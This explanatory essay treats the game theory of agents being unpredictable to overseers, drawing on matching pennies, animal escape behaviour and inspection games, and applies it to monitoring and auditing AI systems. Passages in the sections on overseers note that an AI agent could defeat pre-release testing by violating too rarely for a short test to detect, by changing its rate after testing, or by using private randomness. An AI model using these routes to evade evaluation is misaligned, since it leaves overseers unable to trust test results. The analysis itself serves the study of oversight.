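# When agents gain from being unpredictable to those who monitor them

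## What it means to be unpredictable to an overseer

An overseer watches an agent and acts on a forecast of what the agent will do. For example, a tax office picks which returns to examine, and a company tests an AI system before releasing it. The agent may be an animal, a person, a firm or an AI system. If the overseer's response would leave the agent worse off, the agent may do better when the forecast is wrong. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard account of when this happens and how much unpredictability it takes.

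In the simplest example, a smuggler lands goods each night at site A or site B, and a guard who can cover only one site chooses where to wait. If the smuggler uses A on 70% of nights and the guard knows this, the guard can catch the smuggler 70% of the time by always waiting at A. Copying the smuggler's 70:30 split would lower that to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the smuggler instead tosses a fair coin each night, any schedule the guard chooses will succeed half the time on average, even if the guard knows about the coin.

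### Matching pennies, equilibrium and indifference

Game theorists call this game matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins a penny if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. The guard is the one who wants a match. A catch is worth +1 to the guard and −1 to the smuggler, and a miss is the reverse, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) calculates how much a player loses by being predictable. If the smuggler uses the likelier site with probability p, a guard who always watches that site gains 2p − 1 a night on average. This gain is 0.4 when p is 70% and zero when p is 50%, so the guard can exploit any lean towards either site.

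A player with a pure strategy always takes the same action, while a player with a mixed strategy chooses at random with fixed probabilities, such as 70:30 or 50:50. A player's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. The guard's best response to the 70:30 smuggler is "always A", but the smuggler's best response to that is "always B". The guard then does best by switching to "always B", the smuggler by switching to "always A", and the cycle repeats, so no pair of pure strategies is stable. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Matching pennies has exactly one, in which both players choose each action with 50% probability.

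Oddly, the smuggler has no positive reason to randomise on a given night in this equilibrium. Against a guard who tosses a fair coin, it does equally well at A, at B or with any mix of them. Under the indifference condition, a player mixes two actions only if both give it the same expected payoff, and the other player's mix makes those payoffs equal. To find how often the smuggler uses A, we therefore use the guard's payoffs and solve for the frequency that leaves the guard indifferent between its own actions.

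*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) uses an asymmetric version of the game in which, in equilibrium, raising the overseer's reward changes the agent's behaviour but not the overseer's own. The guard gets 1 for a miss, 2 for a catch at B, and k for a catch at A, where the experimenter can raise k. The smuggler gets 2 for getting through and 1 otherwise, at either site. If the smuggler uses A with probability q, the guard's expected payoff is kq + (1 − q) from watching A and q + 2(1 − q) from watching B, and the two are equal when q = 1/k. When k is 2, the smuggler uses A half the time. If k rises to 8, the smuggler uses A only one night in eight, but the guard still watches A half the time, because the smuggler's payoffs have not changed and only an even split leaves the smuggler indifferent between the sites.

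The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* works through a larger case. A fugitive must cross one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at the far end of one of them. The first bridge is safe, rocks kill one in ten of those who try the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. The fugitive cannot choose a bridge by reasoning alone, because the pursuer can repeat the argument and wait there. If the bridges were equally safe, each side should pick one at random with equal odds, and the fugitive would escape two times in three. With the hazards included, in equilibrium the pursuer watches the safe bridge most, about 40% of the time. The fugitive takes the cobra bridge most, about 37% of the time, against 33% for the rocks and 30% for the safe bridge. These odds leave the pursuer no better off at one bridge than at another, and the fugitive survives about six times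 in ten.

### Unpredictable to whom, and by how much

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a fugitive and his pursuer reason equally well, the fugitive can surprise the pursuer only if he can surprise himself. Unpredictability is therefore a relation between an agent's behaviour and what the overseer knows.

Whether a sequence of moves looks random depends on how an opponent tests it. In *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia imagine a player who plays 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. An opponent who only counts totals finds half zeros and half ones, as a fair coin would give, but one who counts pairs detects the pattern at once. A player could instead write out the whole numbers in binary, one after another (0, 1, 10, 11, 100...), and play the digits in order. Over a long enough run, every block of digits turns up as often as it would by chance, so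 the sequence passes any test that counts blocks, but anyone who has worked out the rule can predict every move. The three researchers conclude that recognising that an opponent is *not* random can be arbitrarily hard, even though randomising one's own moves is easy.

Cryptographers use the same gap. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a few truly random bits, the seed, into a long sequence that no observer with realistic computing power can tell from coin tosses. Such generators exist only if certain functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which nobody has proved. An overseer who has the seed can compute the whole sequence. This matters for AI systems because their overseers may have the code and can use simulation, which means learning what the agent will do by running a copy of it or analysing its code. Against such an overseer, an agent can keep an act unforeseeable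 only by using private randomness, a source of chance whose outcomes the overseer cannot predict even with full knowledge of the agent's design.

An overseer can also know how likely an agent is to make each choice without knowing which one it will make. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025), language models played hide-and-seek against a program that could read the model's probability for each hiding place, but not its actual choice, and searched the most likely place. A hider choosing evenly should escape about 85% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, trained only to continue text, escaped 75.5% of the time. The version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions escaped 31% of the time. Its choices became narrower with that training, although it had no strategic reason to be so easy to find.

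The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy, which Shannon introduced in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible actions, where p is the probability of each action, and it is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the 70:30 smuggler 0.88 bits, and a pure strategy 0 bits. The probabilities are based on what the overseer knows, so the alternating sequence above has an entropy of 1 bit per move for an opponent who only counts totals and 0 for one who has seen the pattern.

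Hubáček and colleagues prove that if a player's moves in matching pennies fall short of one bit of entropy per round by some fraction, an opponent who knows the player's strategy can win at least that fraction of a penny per round. The loss is often well above this minimum. The 70:30 smuggler falls short by 0.12 bits and loses 0.4 pennies per round. To lose nothing over a hundred nights, the smuggler needs a hundred fresh random bits.

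Entropy can mislead when the act of interest is rare. Here, a violation is an act that the overseer wants to prevent and that the agent may gain from, and an agent's violation rate is the share of occasions on which it commits one. An agent with a violation rate of 5% has an entropy of only about 0.29 bits per occasion. It is fairly predictable in the sense that an overseer can be right 95% of the time by always forecasting "no violation", but an overseer who does this will not stop any violations.

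### Instance, rate and outcome

An overseer may fail to predict a particular instance (whether the agent will violate tonight), the overall rate, or the final outcome (whether the agent gets what it was after). An overseer can easily predict one of these without being able to predict another. The guard who faces a coin-tossing smuggler cannot predict which site the smuggler will use on a given night, but knows exactly how often the smuggler uses each one. Suppose the smuggler needs only one successful landing in ten nights. The chance of ten catches in a row is 1 in 1,024, so the guard can be 99.9% sure that the smuggler will succeed without knowing which site to watch tonight.

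Foster found the opposite pattern in language models. Google's Gemma 4 played the guard's role 1,440 times in a game where a catch at A was worth the same as a catch at B. It always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so the model chose each site half the time overall, as equilibrium requires, without randomizing. Anyone who could see the prompt could have predicted every choice.

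An overseer can also misjudge the rate of violations when the agent's behavior involves no randomness. For example, an agent might follow a fixed rule under which it never violates in one setting and always violates in another. An overseer who has seen only the first setting will forecast a rate of zero and be badly wrong about the second.

### Three kinds of overseer

Which of these failures hurts depends on what the overseer does with its forecast.

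Some overseers, such as the guard, the pursuer at the bridges and the hide-and-seek program, predict what an agent will do so that they can intercept it. They have to be in the right place, so they need to predict the agent's particular choice each time. Randomising helps the agent most directly against these overseers.

A tax office, by contrast, checks a random share of returns to deter cheating, so it does not need to guess which returns are false. It needs an audit probability (the chance that it checks a given act) high enough that cheating brings an expected loss. If an agent gains 1 from a violation the office misses and loses 9 from one it finds, that happens once the audit probability passes 10%. The overseer is the one that gains from being unpredictable here. Because the office chooses its checks at random, the agent cannot lower its risk by randomizing the day on which it cheats.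 In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) suggested a version of this for arms control, in which states might monitor an agreement by sampling each other's forces, enough to show whether the other side is complying without revealing so much that a surprise attack becomes easier.

The remaining kind of overseer watches the agent for a while, estimates how often it violates, and uses that estimate to decide how far to trust it afterwards. Companies that evaluate an AI model before release do this. They rarely need to predict a particular violation, but they do need to know the rate, and they need it to hold after the test is over. Foster notes that further observations give increasingly precise estimates of a model's choice probabilities if its behaviour remains stable. This overseer relies mainly on that condition. An agent will defeat it by violating too rarely for a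 short test to detect, or by changing its rate after the test, and it doesn't have to look erratic in either case.

In practice, oversight often combines several activities. A company may test a model before release, sample its work afterwards and try to block certain acts as they happen. An argument that holds for one of these activities can fail for another.

### The question and four answers

There are four competing views on when an agent gains from making its overseer's forecasts fail, how unpredictable it needs to be to gain, and what this means for monitoring and auditing AI systems. These views are not always about the same kind of overseer.

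One view, mostly from biology, is that being predicted leads to erratic behaviour, as when hunted animals flee too irregularly for a pursuer to anticipate their movements. Biologists call this protean behaviour.

Another view comes from inspection games, in which an inspector with costly or limited checks faces an agent that may break the rules. On this view, the inspector's incentives determine how often agents break the rules, much as the guard's prize at site A determined how often the smuggler went there.

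The view most at odds with these is that agents often gain more from being predictable. Schelling observed that randomising to avoid anticipation belongs to games of pure conflict, and that where interests partly coincide, a player often cares more that the other side anticipates it correctly. Mathematical results give this some support. In repeated zero-sum games, the amount of randomness players need grows with every round. But Hubáček and colleagues prove that players can sustain an equilibrium with a fixed number of random bits, however long they play, in games where each player has some equilibrium that gives it a higher payoff than the worst the others could force on it.

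The last view is that most unpredictability arises without any strategy. Behaviour can be hard to predict because the agent is complicated, or because it reacts to details that the overseer never thought to record, such as the order of two options in a prompt. If this is right, an auditor cannot infer from an AI system's erratic behaviour alone that the system gains from it.

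## The case from animals: being predicted makes erratic behaviour pay

Many animals flee from predators in ways that look haphazard. Some zigzag, spin, loop or bounce, and a group under attack may scatter in all directions. Such behaviour is called protean, after Proteus, the Greek sea god who kept changing shape so that nobody could hold him. Sandhu, Gulrez and Mansell (2020), in *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt*, trace the term to Chance and Russell (1959) and to Humphries and Driver, who built a general theory around it in papers of 1967 and 1970. Here the prey is the agent, and the predator is the overseer, who predicts where the prey will be a moment from now.

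Humphries and Driver applied the term to more than a single fleeing animal. When a group scatters, the predator faces several erratic movers at once and has to choose between them. In a tightly packed group, individuals keep changing places, which makes it hard to pick one out. Some species also change colour as they move. Others move erratically all the time, which helps protect them from attackers they have not noticed. *Unpredictable movement as an anti-predator strategy* (Richardson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2018) gives the ordinary flight of many flies and butterflies as an example.

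Irregular movement could help prey within a single chase by confusing the predator and delaying its reactions. It could also help over many encounters, because a predator cannot learn to counter movements that follow no pattern. Humphries and Driver argued that natural selection has favoured this irregularity. They also expected more kinds of escape behaviour to evolve over time, since an animal that flees in a way its predator has never met should have an advantage.

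Tentacled snakes exploit the predictable way fish escape. A startled fish typically bends its body into a C shape and then shoots off, and the snakes predict where it will go. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022), in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, cite research on these snakes when they suggest that predators might anticipate any prey that always escapes at the same angle.

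### From flight to social life

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in *Protean Primates* (1997), extended the argument from flight to social life. The chapter appeared in a volume on "Machiavellian intelligence", the idea that primates' intelligence evolved because it lets them predict and manipulate one another. Miller argues that evolution should also favour unpredictability, because if an animal loses when its rivals predict it, then the better they become at predicting, the more it gains from acting in ways they cannot anticipate. Competitive games often favour mixed strategies for the same reason. Miller expects this to apply to abstract social tactics as well as to prey dodging predators.

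Miller proposes six possible types of social proteanism in primates and a model in which mate choice developed this unpredictability into human creative intelligence. These are hypotheses about what evolution could have produced. The argument implies that selection should favour unpredictability, but not how strongly, and other pressures on behaviour could easily outweigh weak selection. It also assumes that animals can behave irregularly when it benefits them, an ability researchers have tested in laboratory games with primates.

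Miller also complains in the chapter that psychologists attribute variation in behaviour either to adaptation, meaning a systematic response to circumstances, or to error, meaning noise. Standard statistical tools build in the same division. Researchers who use them would class behaviour that is noisy because noise is useful as error, and would not look for its function. The complaint is fair, but it makes research harder, because researchers now need a way to tell useful noise from ordinary noise.

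### What the argument needs

Suppose a predator must choose a side before its prey moves. It catches the prey 80% of the time if it lunges towards the side the prey takes, and 20% of the time if it lunges the other way. If the prey always breaks left, a predator that has learned this will lunge left and succeed in 80% of attacks. If the prey breaks left or right at random, the predator will succeed in only 50%, whichever side it chooses. Moving at random therefore cuts the prey's risk by 30 percentage points, but only because the predator must act on a prediction.

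Now suppose the predator can also wait to see which way the prey goes before chasing it. If this works 75% of the time, the predator will do it against the random prey, and the gain from irregularity shrinks to 5 percentage points. If it works 80% of the time or more, there is no gain.

Random turns may also endanger the prey, since half of them might take it away from cover or slow it down. If the predator can hold back and still succeed 75% of the time, and these turns add more than 5 percentage points to the prey's risk of capture, the prey would do better to flee the same way every time.

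The case from animals holds only if the predator acts on a forecast of the prey's movements, the prey loses little by varying them, and the predator can't easily manage without the forecast. Watching an animal zigzag doesn't show whether any of these conditions is met. The evidence has also been slow to arrive. Almost sixty years after Chance and Russell, Richardson and colleagues could find only one earlier experiment on whether protean behaviour helps prey to escape. *Antipredator defences in motion* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a review of how animals avoid predators while moving, still found that evidence for the theories was often missing or conflicting.

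### Whether threatened animals become harder to predict

Some animals become less predictable when attacked. Herbert-Read, Ward and colleagues, in *Escape path complexity and its context dependency in Pacific blue-eyes* (2017), attacked individual small fish and measured how complicated their swimming paths were. The paths became more complicated straight after the attack and stayed that way for at least ten seconds. Closer attacks produced more complicated paths. This fits the theory, since a predator at close range is most likely to benefit from predicting the fish's path. But a frightened fish might also swim erratically for reasons unrelated to what the predator can predict.

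Jerboas, desert rodents that move on two legs, allow a comparison between species. Owls and snakes hunt them by ballistic interception, predicting where the prey is heading and striking there. For *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2017) caught wild jerboas of two species and jirds, four-legged rodents from the same habitat. They filmed the animals responding to a simulated predator and calculated the entropy of each species' paths, based on where an animal might be next in three dimensions, relative to its current position.

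Entropy measures unpredictability better than variability, which earlier researchers used. An animal that weaves from side to side in a regular wave can double the wave's width, and so vary its path more, without becoming harder to predict.

The jerboas *Allactaga elater* and *Dipus sagitta* scored −9.9 and −12.6, and the jirds scored −13.9. (Entropy over a continuous space can be negative, and a higher score still means less predictable movement.) *Allactaga* was clearly less predictable than the jirds, but *Dipus* differed from them only marginally, with p-values of about 0.06, which surprised the researchers. Both jerboas moved up and down more than the jirds did, and *Allactaga* also turned more.

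In laboratory runs, a third jerboa species hopped, skipped and ran at overlapping speeds, whereas many running animals change gait as they speed up, to save energy. Moore and colleagues therefore concluded that jerboas switch gaits to manoeuvre.

To link unpredictability to survival, Moore and colleagues looked at how much time each species spent in the open. The jerboas explored the whole enclosure, while the jirds kept close to the walls. Biologists generally take such boldness as a sign that an animal is good at escaping. The evidence is indirect, since nobody recorded a capture or an escape. Jerboas also differ from jirds in many ways besides the entropy of their paths. For example, an animal that can leap clear of a strike may venture into the open for that reason, even if its leaps are predictable.

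### People as predators

Researchers can control how simulated prey move, and human participants follow instructions better than animal predators do. In the experiment that Richardson and colleagues had found, Jones, Jackson and Ruxton (2011) asked people to catch computer-generated prey. Some prey had turning angles drawn at random from a wide range and others from a narrow one, and people caught fewer of those with the wide range. However, both kinds turned at random, and prey with the wider range would usually turn more sharply too, so the result cannot separate the effect of unpredictability from that of sharp turns.

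Richardson and colleagues therefore built virtual prey that could be entirely regular. Forty students wore virtual-reality headsets and tried for ten seconds to keep a small red circle on a black sphere that moved around them. The sphere moved in straight steps and turned after each one. Its speed, the distance between turns and the angle of the turn were each fixed at a low value, fixed at a high value, or drawn at random every time. The angle, for example, was always 18°, always 90°, or a random value between the two. This gave 27 kinds of prey, and each student faced all of them in random order.

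The researchers also scored how complex each path was, using the entropy of a set of numbers that describe its shape. Loosely, a path scores higher if it takes more independent patterns of movement to reproduce it. As the theory predicts, students' aim got worse as complexity rose, and prey with more random elements had more complex paths. But the number of random elements had only a modest effect on students' aim, and prey with none were as hard to follow as prey with all three. These regular prey typically travelled in spirals. An observer who worked out a spiral's fixed rule could predict the prey's position at every moment, but students turning their heads to follow it could not use the rule.

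Students did worst against fast prey, whatever the angle of the turns, and best against slow prey. Random turning made fast prey harder to follow than either narrow or wide fixed turns did, but it made no difference when speed also varied at random. The hardest prey to follow combined a fixed high speed with random turning angles, so randomising every part of a movement was not the best way to avoid the students' aim.

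Richardson and colleagues point out that spiralling may take an animal less effort than true irregularity while protecting it equally well. Midges spiral as they take off, which Humphries and Driver had counted as protean. If the Richardson result holds for the midges' predators, the midges benefit from being hard to track and don't need to be random. But the students only had to aim at the prey, without catching any, and they met each kind once, so they had little chance to learn its habits. The experiment therefore tests whether irregularity confuses a predator during a chase, but not whether it stops a predator from learning over many chases, where true randomness ought to have an advantage over a spiral.

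None of these simulated prey could see what was chasing them. Sandhu and colleagues had people play both predator and prey, which let some of the prey see their pursuer. Forty participants worked in pairs on opposite sides of a transparent board marked with hexagons. The predator moved a magnet and the prey moved a laser dot, one hexagon at a time, to the beat of a metronome. In three conditions the prey followed a printed track, which was a regular wave, partly random or random. In the fourth, the prey chose its own moves.

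Prey that chose their own moves stayed more than two standard deviations further from the predator than prey on any of the tracks, a very large difference for an experiment of this kind. But the random tracks gave prey no advantage over the regular wave. The predator stayed somewhat further from prey on the wave, apparently because some players hung back and then moved to cut the prey off.

A predator that plans an interception may keep its distance until the end, so average distance is a poor guide to how close the prey on the printed tracks came to capture. It is a better guide to the free prey's advantage, because that gap is so much larger. Sandhu and colleagues think these players simply kept moving to wherever the predator was furthest away. That rule is predictable in principle, but if the predators tried to predict their opponents' moves, they got no benefit from it. The prey did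 well without needing to randomise.

### When the predator can adjust

Szopa-Comley and Ioannou tested the learning version of the theory with live blue acara cichlids, predatory fish that chase guppies in the wild. The prey was an artificial lure, which a robot beneath the tank moved with magnets. The lure held food that the fish could eat if they caught it. When a fish came within 27 cm, the lure fled in a straight line at about 16 cm a second. It always fled at the same angle to the line of approach for half of the fish, and at a new random angle each time for the other half. Each fish had 20 trials, for a total of 540.

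The fish did learn to predict how their prey would flee. Prey that flees directly away takes longer to catch than prey that flees to the side, and fish whose prey always fled directly away approached faster, even before the prey had moved. When prey fled at random angles, the fish's approach speed was unrelated to the angle the prey was about to take. Fish that approached faster also caught their prey sooner, so the experiment was a good test of whether random escape angles protect prey by preventing prediction.

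But the random prey took no longer to catch. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou compared a dozen statistical models of capture time, and those that included the prey's predictability fitted no better than those that left it out. The fish with random prey had settled on an intermediate approach speed, which was adequate whichever way the prey went, and then compensated during the chase. When the prey broke off to the side or back towards them, these fish accelerated harder than fish chasing predictable prey, and there was some evidence that they also turned faster.

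The result is stronger evidence against the theory than the human experiments are, because the first condition clearly held. These fish used forecasts when they could get them. They also had an easy substitute, so losing the forecast did them little harm. In the worked example above, the cichlids held back and chased.

Unpredictable prey did make the fish accelerate harder, which uses energy, and this may be the best remaining argument for random escape angles. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou suggest that over longer chases with repeated unpredictable turns, the extra effort could build up until the predator prefers to hunt something else. Their fish had only one kind of prey, so they could not switch. An agent might similarly gain from being unpredictable to an overseer that catches it just as often, if the overseer can turn to easier targets.

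The experiment also doesn't fully represent escapes in the wild. The lure fled slowly, from a distance and in a straight line, whereas many prey react only when the predator is very close, and some keep turning as they flee. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou think random escapes may work better against ambush predators, which usually cannot change course once they have struck.

Evidence from other live predators is mixed. Richardson and colleagues describe a study by Combes and others (2012) in which dragonflies attacked fruit flies in the air. The flies rarely took evasive action, but the erratic turns in their ordinary flight caused more failed attacks than deliberate dodges did. This is the clearest case of erratic movement defeating a real predator, and it fits the idea that such movement serves as insurance. But the result would be the same if flies turned erratically for some other reason, such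 as searching for food, and gained protection as a side effect.

*Prey movement, size, and glossiness interact to impact praying mantid attack behaviors* (2025) reports an experiment in which praying mantids attacked animated prey. The mantids did not improve with practice, and the researchers suggest this may be because half of the treatments involved erratic paths, which are hard to learn. If so, mantids should improve when all the prey move regularly, but the lack of improvement across a mixture of treatments does not show that they would.

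Whether unpredictability protects prey from jumping spiders seems to depend on the individual spider. Sandhu and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Chang and others in which docile spiders did better against predictable prey and aggressive ones did better against unpredictable prey. Becoming unpredictable may therefore make an animal safer from one predator but easier for another to catch.

### Escape angles from geometry

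If random escape angles did not protect the robotic prey, it is harder to explain why insects, frogs, fish, lizards and deer all vary their escape direction. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou suggest that an animal's body or senses may limit the angles it can choose, or that several directions may be equally good. Kawabata, Akada and colleagues (2023) worked out the second suggestion in detail in *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model*.

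Earlier geometric models gave each prey animal a single best escape angle, which depended on its speed relative to the predator's. Real animals often have two or more favourite angles with a gap between them. The geometric models don't explain this well, because they imply that escapes should cluster around one angle. Unpredictability doesn't explain it well either, because an animal trying to be unpredictable would have no reason to leave a gap.

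Kawabata and colleagues added two facts to the earlier models: prey need time to turn before they can flee, and an ambush predator's strike ends after a certain distance. The strike therefore covers a danger zone with sides and a far end. For each escape direction, the model compares the time the prey needs to leave the zone with the time the predator's mouth needs to reach the same exit point. The best direction leaves the prey the most time to spare.

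This gives the prey two good escape routes. It can dart sideways out of the path of the strike, or flee almost straight ahead of the predator and outrun its reach. A direction between the two leads to the far corner of the danger zone, which takes longer to reach. In one of the paper's examples, a prey fish that flees at 140° or 170° from the predator's line of approach escapes, but one that flees at 157° gets caught. The model thus explains the gap between the preferred angles by the slower escape in between, without reference to what the predator can predict.

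To test the model, the researchers startled 23 young red sea bream by using rubber bands to shoot a cast of a predatory fish towards them, and recorded 264 escapes. The fish favoured angles of about 120–130° and 170–180°, though in a smaller group of escapes they crossed in front of the predator. In 971 of the model's 1,000 simulated sets of escapes, a statistical test found no significant difference from the real ones. Versions of the model that left out the turning time, the end of the strike, or both did far worse.

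The fit is close partly because Kawabata and colleagues chose the predator's speed and strike length to suit the same escapes that they then compared with the model. They did check both values against earlier recordings of the same two species. The strike length was at the upper limit of those recorded and the speed was above the recorded average, so the fish may have been behaving as if the predator were somewhat more dangerous than it was.

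Geometry only partly determined which of the two exits the fish chose. They took the best exit 81% of the time when it saved more than 6 milliseconds over the second best, but only 55% of the time when it saved less than 2 milliseconds. Kawabata and colleagues conclude that prey combine the two tactics, fleeing in the best direction when there is a clear best and making their direction hard for the predator to predict when there isn't.

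The 55% is compatible with that reading but can be explained without it. A fish that cannot tell two exits apart to within 2 milliseconds will split its choices about evenly even if no predator ever tried to predict it. In matching pennies, a player at equilibrium is indifferent between its actions because of the opponent's response, whereas here the shape of the strike makes the two exits nearly equal before the predator has learned anything. Evidence that the split shifts when a predator learns to expect one exit would favour the protean account. The experiment could not show this because the bream came from a hatchery and had never met a predator. Kawabata and colleagues propose presenting real predators with dummy prey that take each exit with a set probability, to find out which mix works best.

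Their result suggests why some prey might give up little safety by being unpredictable. An animal with two equally good exits loses no safety by choosing between them at random, but one with a single good exit is less safe whenever it goes another way. The bream took the worse exit less often as the difference between the exits grew.

Irregular timing can also put prey at a disadvantage. Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Mass enhances speed but diminishes turn capacity in terrestrial pursuit predators*, note that an animal running on flat ground can only turn left or right, and that if it turns too early, the predator can cut the corner and gain on it. They therefore expect natural selection to favour a turn in a random direction just before the predator comes within reach, which would make the direction unpredictable but the timing fairly predictable.

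Researchers have done much less to test the assumption that erratic movement takes an animal little effort than the assumption that it works. *Condition dependence of (un)predictability in escape behavior of a grasshopper species* (2023) tests the first by altering grasshoppers' physical condition and measuring how variable their escapes are. If unpredictability takes effort, weakened animals should escape less unpredictably. The paper identifies only one earlier study on the question.

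### Which pursuers make unpredictability pay

Sea urchins, by contrast, become easier to predict when they sense predatory snails. In *The scent of fear makes sea urchins go ballistic*, Pagès, Bartumeus and colleagues (2021) placed urchins one at a time in the middle of a round tank three metres across and photographed them every 30 seconds until they neared the edge. Twenty-nine urchins moved through clean seawater, and another 21 moved through water in which six predatory snails had spent the night. The urchins that could sense snails moved 34% faster and 28% straighter, and the entropy of their turns was 13% lower. Paths in clean water ranged from aimless wandering to nearly straight lines, but most urchins that sensed snails moved in nearly straight lines.

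A snail is slow and follows its prey, so it doesn't need to predict where an urchin will go. The urchin therefore gains nothing by hiding where it is headed, and every unnecessary turn reduces its lead. Pagès and colleagues expect that fleeing in a straight line would fail against a fast fish, though urchins mostly avoid fish by hiding in crevices during the day. They tested only the scent of snails, so the comparison with fish remains a prediction.

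The snail and the owl are at opposite ends of a range that runs from simple pursuit to ballistic interception. Moore and colleagues distinguish simple pursuit, which the faster or more enduring animal tends to win, from the interception that owls and snakes practise. An intercepting predator must choose its point of attack in advance and cannot easily correct a mistake. The predator that Kawabata and colleagues imitated hardly changed direction after starting its strike in five recorded attacks on sea bream. The argument for protean behaviour is strongest against intercepting predators, but this is also where it has been tested least. Nobody has yet given an ambush predator both regular and random prey and counted the captures, as Szopa-Comley and Ioannou did for a predator that chases.

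The cichlids fall in between. They use a forecast if they have one but can correct their course as they go, and prey that moved randomly made them work harder but didn't evade them for longer. An animal much faster than its pursuer will get away whatever path it takes, and a much slower one will usually be caught, so the path decides the outcome only when the two are fairly evenly matched in speed. The best tactic may also depend on the number of pursuers. Richardson and colleagues report that prey tend to turn sharply when fleeing one predator but often run almost straight when several are chasing them.

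The benefit of being unpredictable therefore depends less on how well a pursuer can predict than on how committed it is to its prediction by the time the prey moves. A guard who must pick one landing site for the night is fully committed, like an owl in mid-strike, so a smuggler gains by tossing a coin to choose where to land. A guard with a fast boat, who can wait offshore until the smuggler's lamp appears, is more like the cichlid. The coin toss will make that guard use some extra fuel, but it won't save many cargoes.

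## The case from inspection games: the inspector's incentives set the violation rate

A hunting owl gains from every catch, but an inspector who visits a factory that is keeping the rules has spent money and found no violation. The inspector therefore has to decide whether to inspect at all, and the inspected agent's best choice depends on that decision.

Game theorists began studying inspection games in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of treaty verification. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish inspection games from two related problems. In quality control, nobody hides the faults on purpose. When a destroyer hunts a submarine, the submarine hides on purpose but breaks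 no rule. In an inspection game the agent does break a rule, and the inspector, unlike a predator, mainly aims to deter violations "by the risk of early detection", a phrase Avenhaus and Krieger take from an international treaty.

### The two-by-two game

On a single occasion, the agent chooses whether to comply or violate, and the inspector chooses whether to inspect, each without seeing the other's choice. The agent gets 0 if it complies. If it violates, it gains g when there is no inspection and loses a penalty f when there is one. The inspector loses c by inspecting, whatever the agent does, but an inspection always catches a violation in time to prevent the harm. If a violation goes uncaught, the inspector loses h, which is greater than c.

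| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | inspector −c, agent 0 | inspector −c, agent −f |
| Inspector stays away | inspector 0, agent 0 | inspector −h, agent g |

If the agent is sure to comply, the inspector saves c by staying away, but then the agent gains g by violating. Since c is less than h, a sure violation is worth inspecting, and sure inspection makes the agent comply again. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, as in matching pennies, with each player randomizing so that the other is indifferent between their two options.

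Let p be the audit probability and q the violation rate. The agent gets (1 − p)g − pf on average from a violation and 0 from complying, so it is indifferent when p = g/(g + f). The inspector loses c by inspecting and an average of qh by not inspecting, so it is indifferent when q = c/h. The agent's payoffs, g and f, therefore determine the audit probability, and the inspector's payoffs, c and h, determine the violation rate.

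Suppose the agent gains 2 from an uncaught violation and loses 8 from a caught one, while an inspection costs 1 and an uncaught violation does harm worth 20. The inspection probability is then 2/10, or 20%, and the violation rate is 1/20, or 5%.

If the penalty rose from 8 to 16 and the inspector went on checking 20% of occasions, a violation would lose the agent 1.6 on average (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 16), so the agent would stop. The checks would then find nothing, and the inspector would save money by making fewer of them. In the new equilibrium, the audit probability is 2/18, or about 11%, and the violation rate is still 5%. The inspector spends about 0.09 less per occasion on inspections, but undetected violations rise from 4% to 4.4% of occasions, and the extra harm exactly offsets the saving. The inspector's total cost is 1 in both cases.

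Reducing violations requires changing the inspector's payoffs. If the cost of an inspection falls from 1 to 0.5, the violation rate halves to 2.5%. The same happens if the inspector's employer doubles the penalty for each missed violation. The audit probability stays at 20% in both cases. A lower inspection cost makes the inspector willing to inspect on weaker suspicion, so the agent can get away with fewer violations before inspection becomes worthwhile. Similarly, in the smuggling game, a bigger reward for a catch at site A changed the smuggler's strategy but not the guard's.

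### Ticket checks in Munich

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies a version of the game to Munich's transport network. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus points out that profit is a strange test of inspection. A lone inspector would collect plenty of fines because hardly anyone would pay the fare, while enough inspectors would make everyone pay and collect no fines.

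A passenger who buys a ticket pays the fare, while a fare dodger pays a fine only if inspected. The two choices cost the same on average when the probability of inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. Avenhaus found that Munich's actual figures roughly fitted this formula. The network is indifferent between checking and not checking when fines just cover the cost of the checks, which happens when the share of fare dodgers equals the cost of one check divided by the fine.

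The second prediction failed. The inspectors were recovering only half their cost, so they must have been finding about half as many dodgers as the formula implies. Avenhaus suggests that the checks were not truly random. Regular dodgers learn to recognise inspectors and get away before being checked, and the inspectors took too little account of how much passengers differ in when and how often they travel. Both explanations are plausible, but so is the simpler one that many people buy tickets because they think they should, which the model leaves out by design.

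The Munich game also differs from the basic one in that the fine goes to the network, so it appears in the inspector's payoffs as well as the passenger's. If the fine doubles, the equilibrium audit probability and the share of fare dodgers both halve.

### Do penalties reduce crime?

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker suggested that the state could enforce the law most cheaply by combining very high penalties with a low chance of catching offenders. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, treated crime as a game between criminals and police and used the algebra above to reach the opposite conclusion. If the game has only a mixed equilibrium, a harsher penalty changes how often the police enforce the law but not the crime rate.

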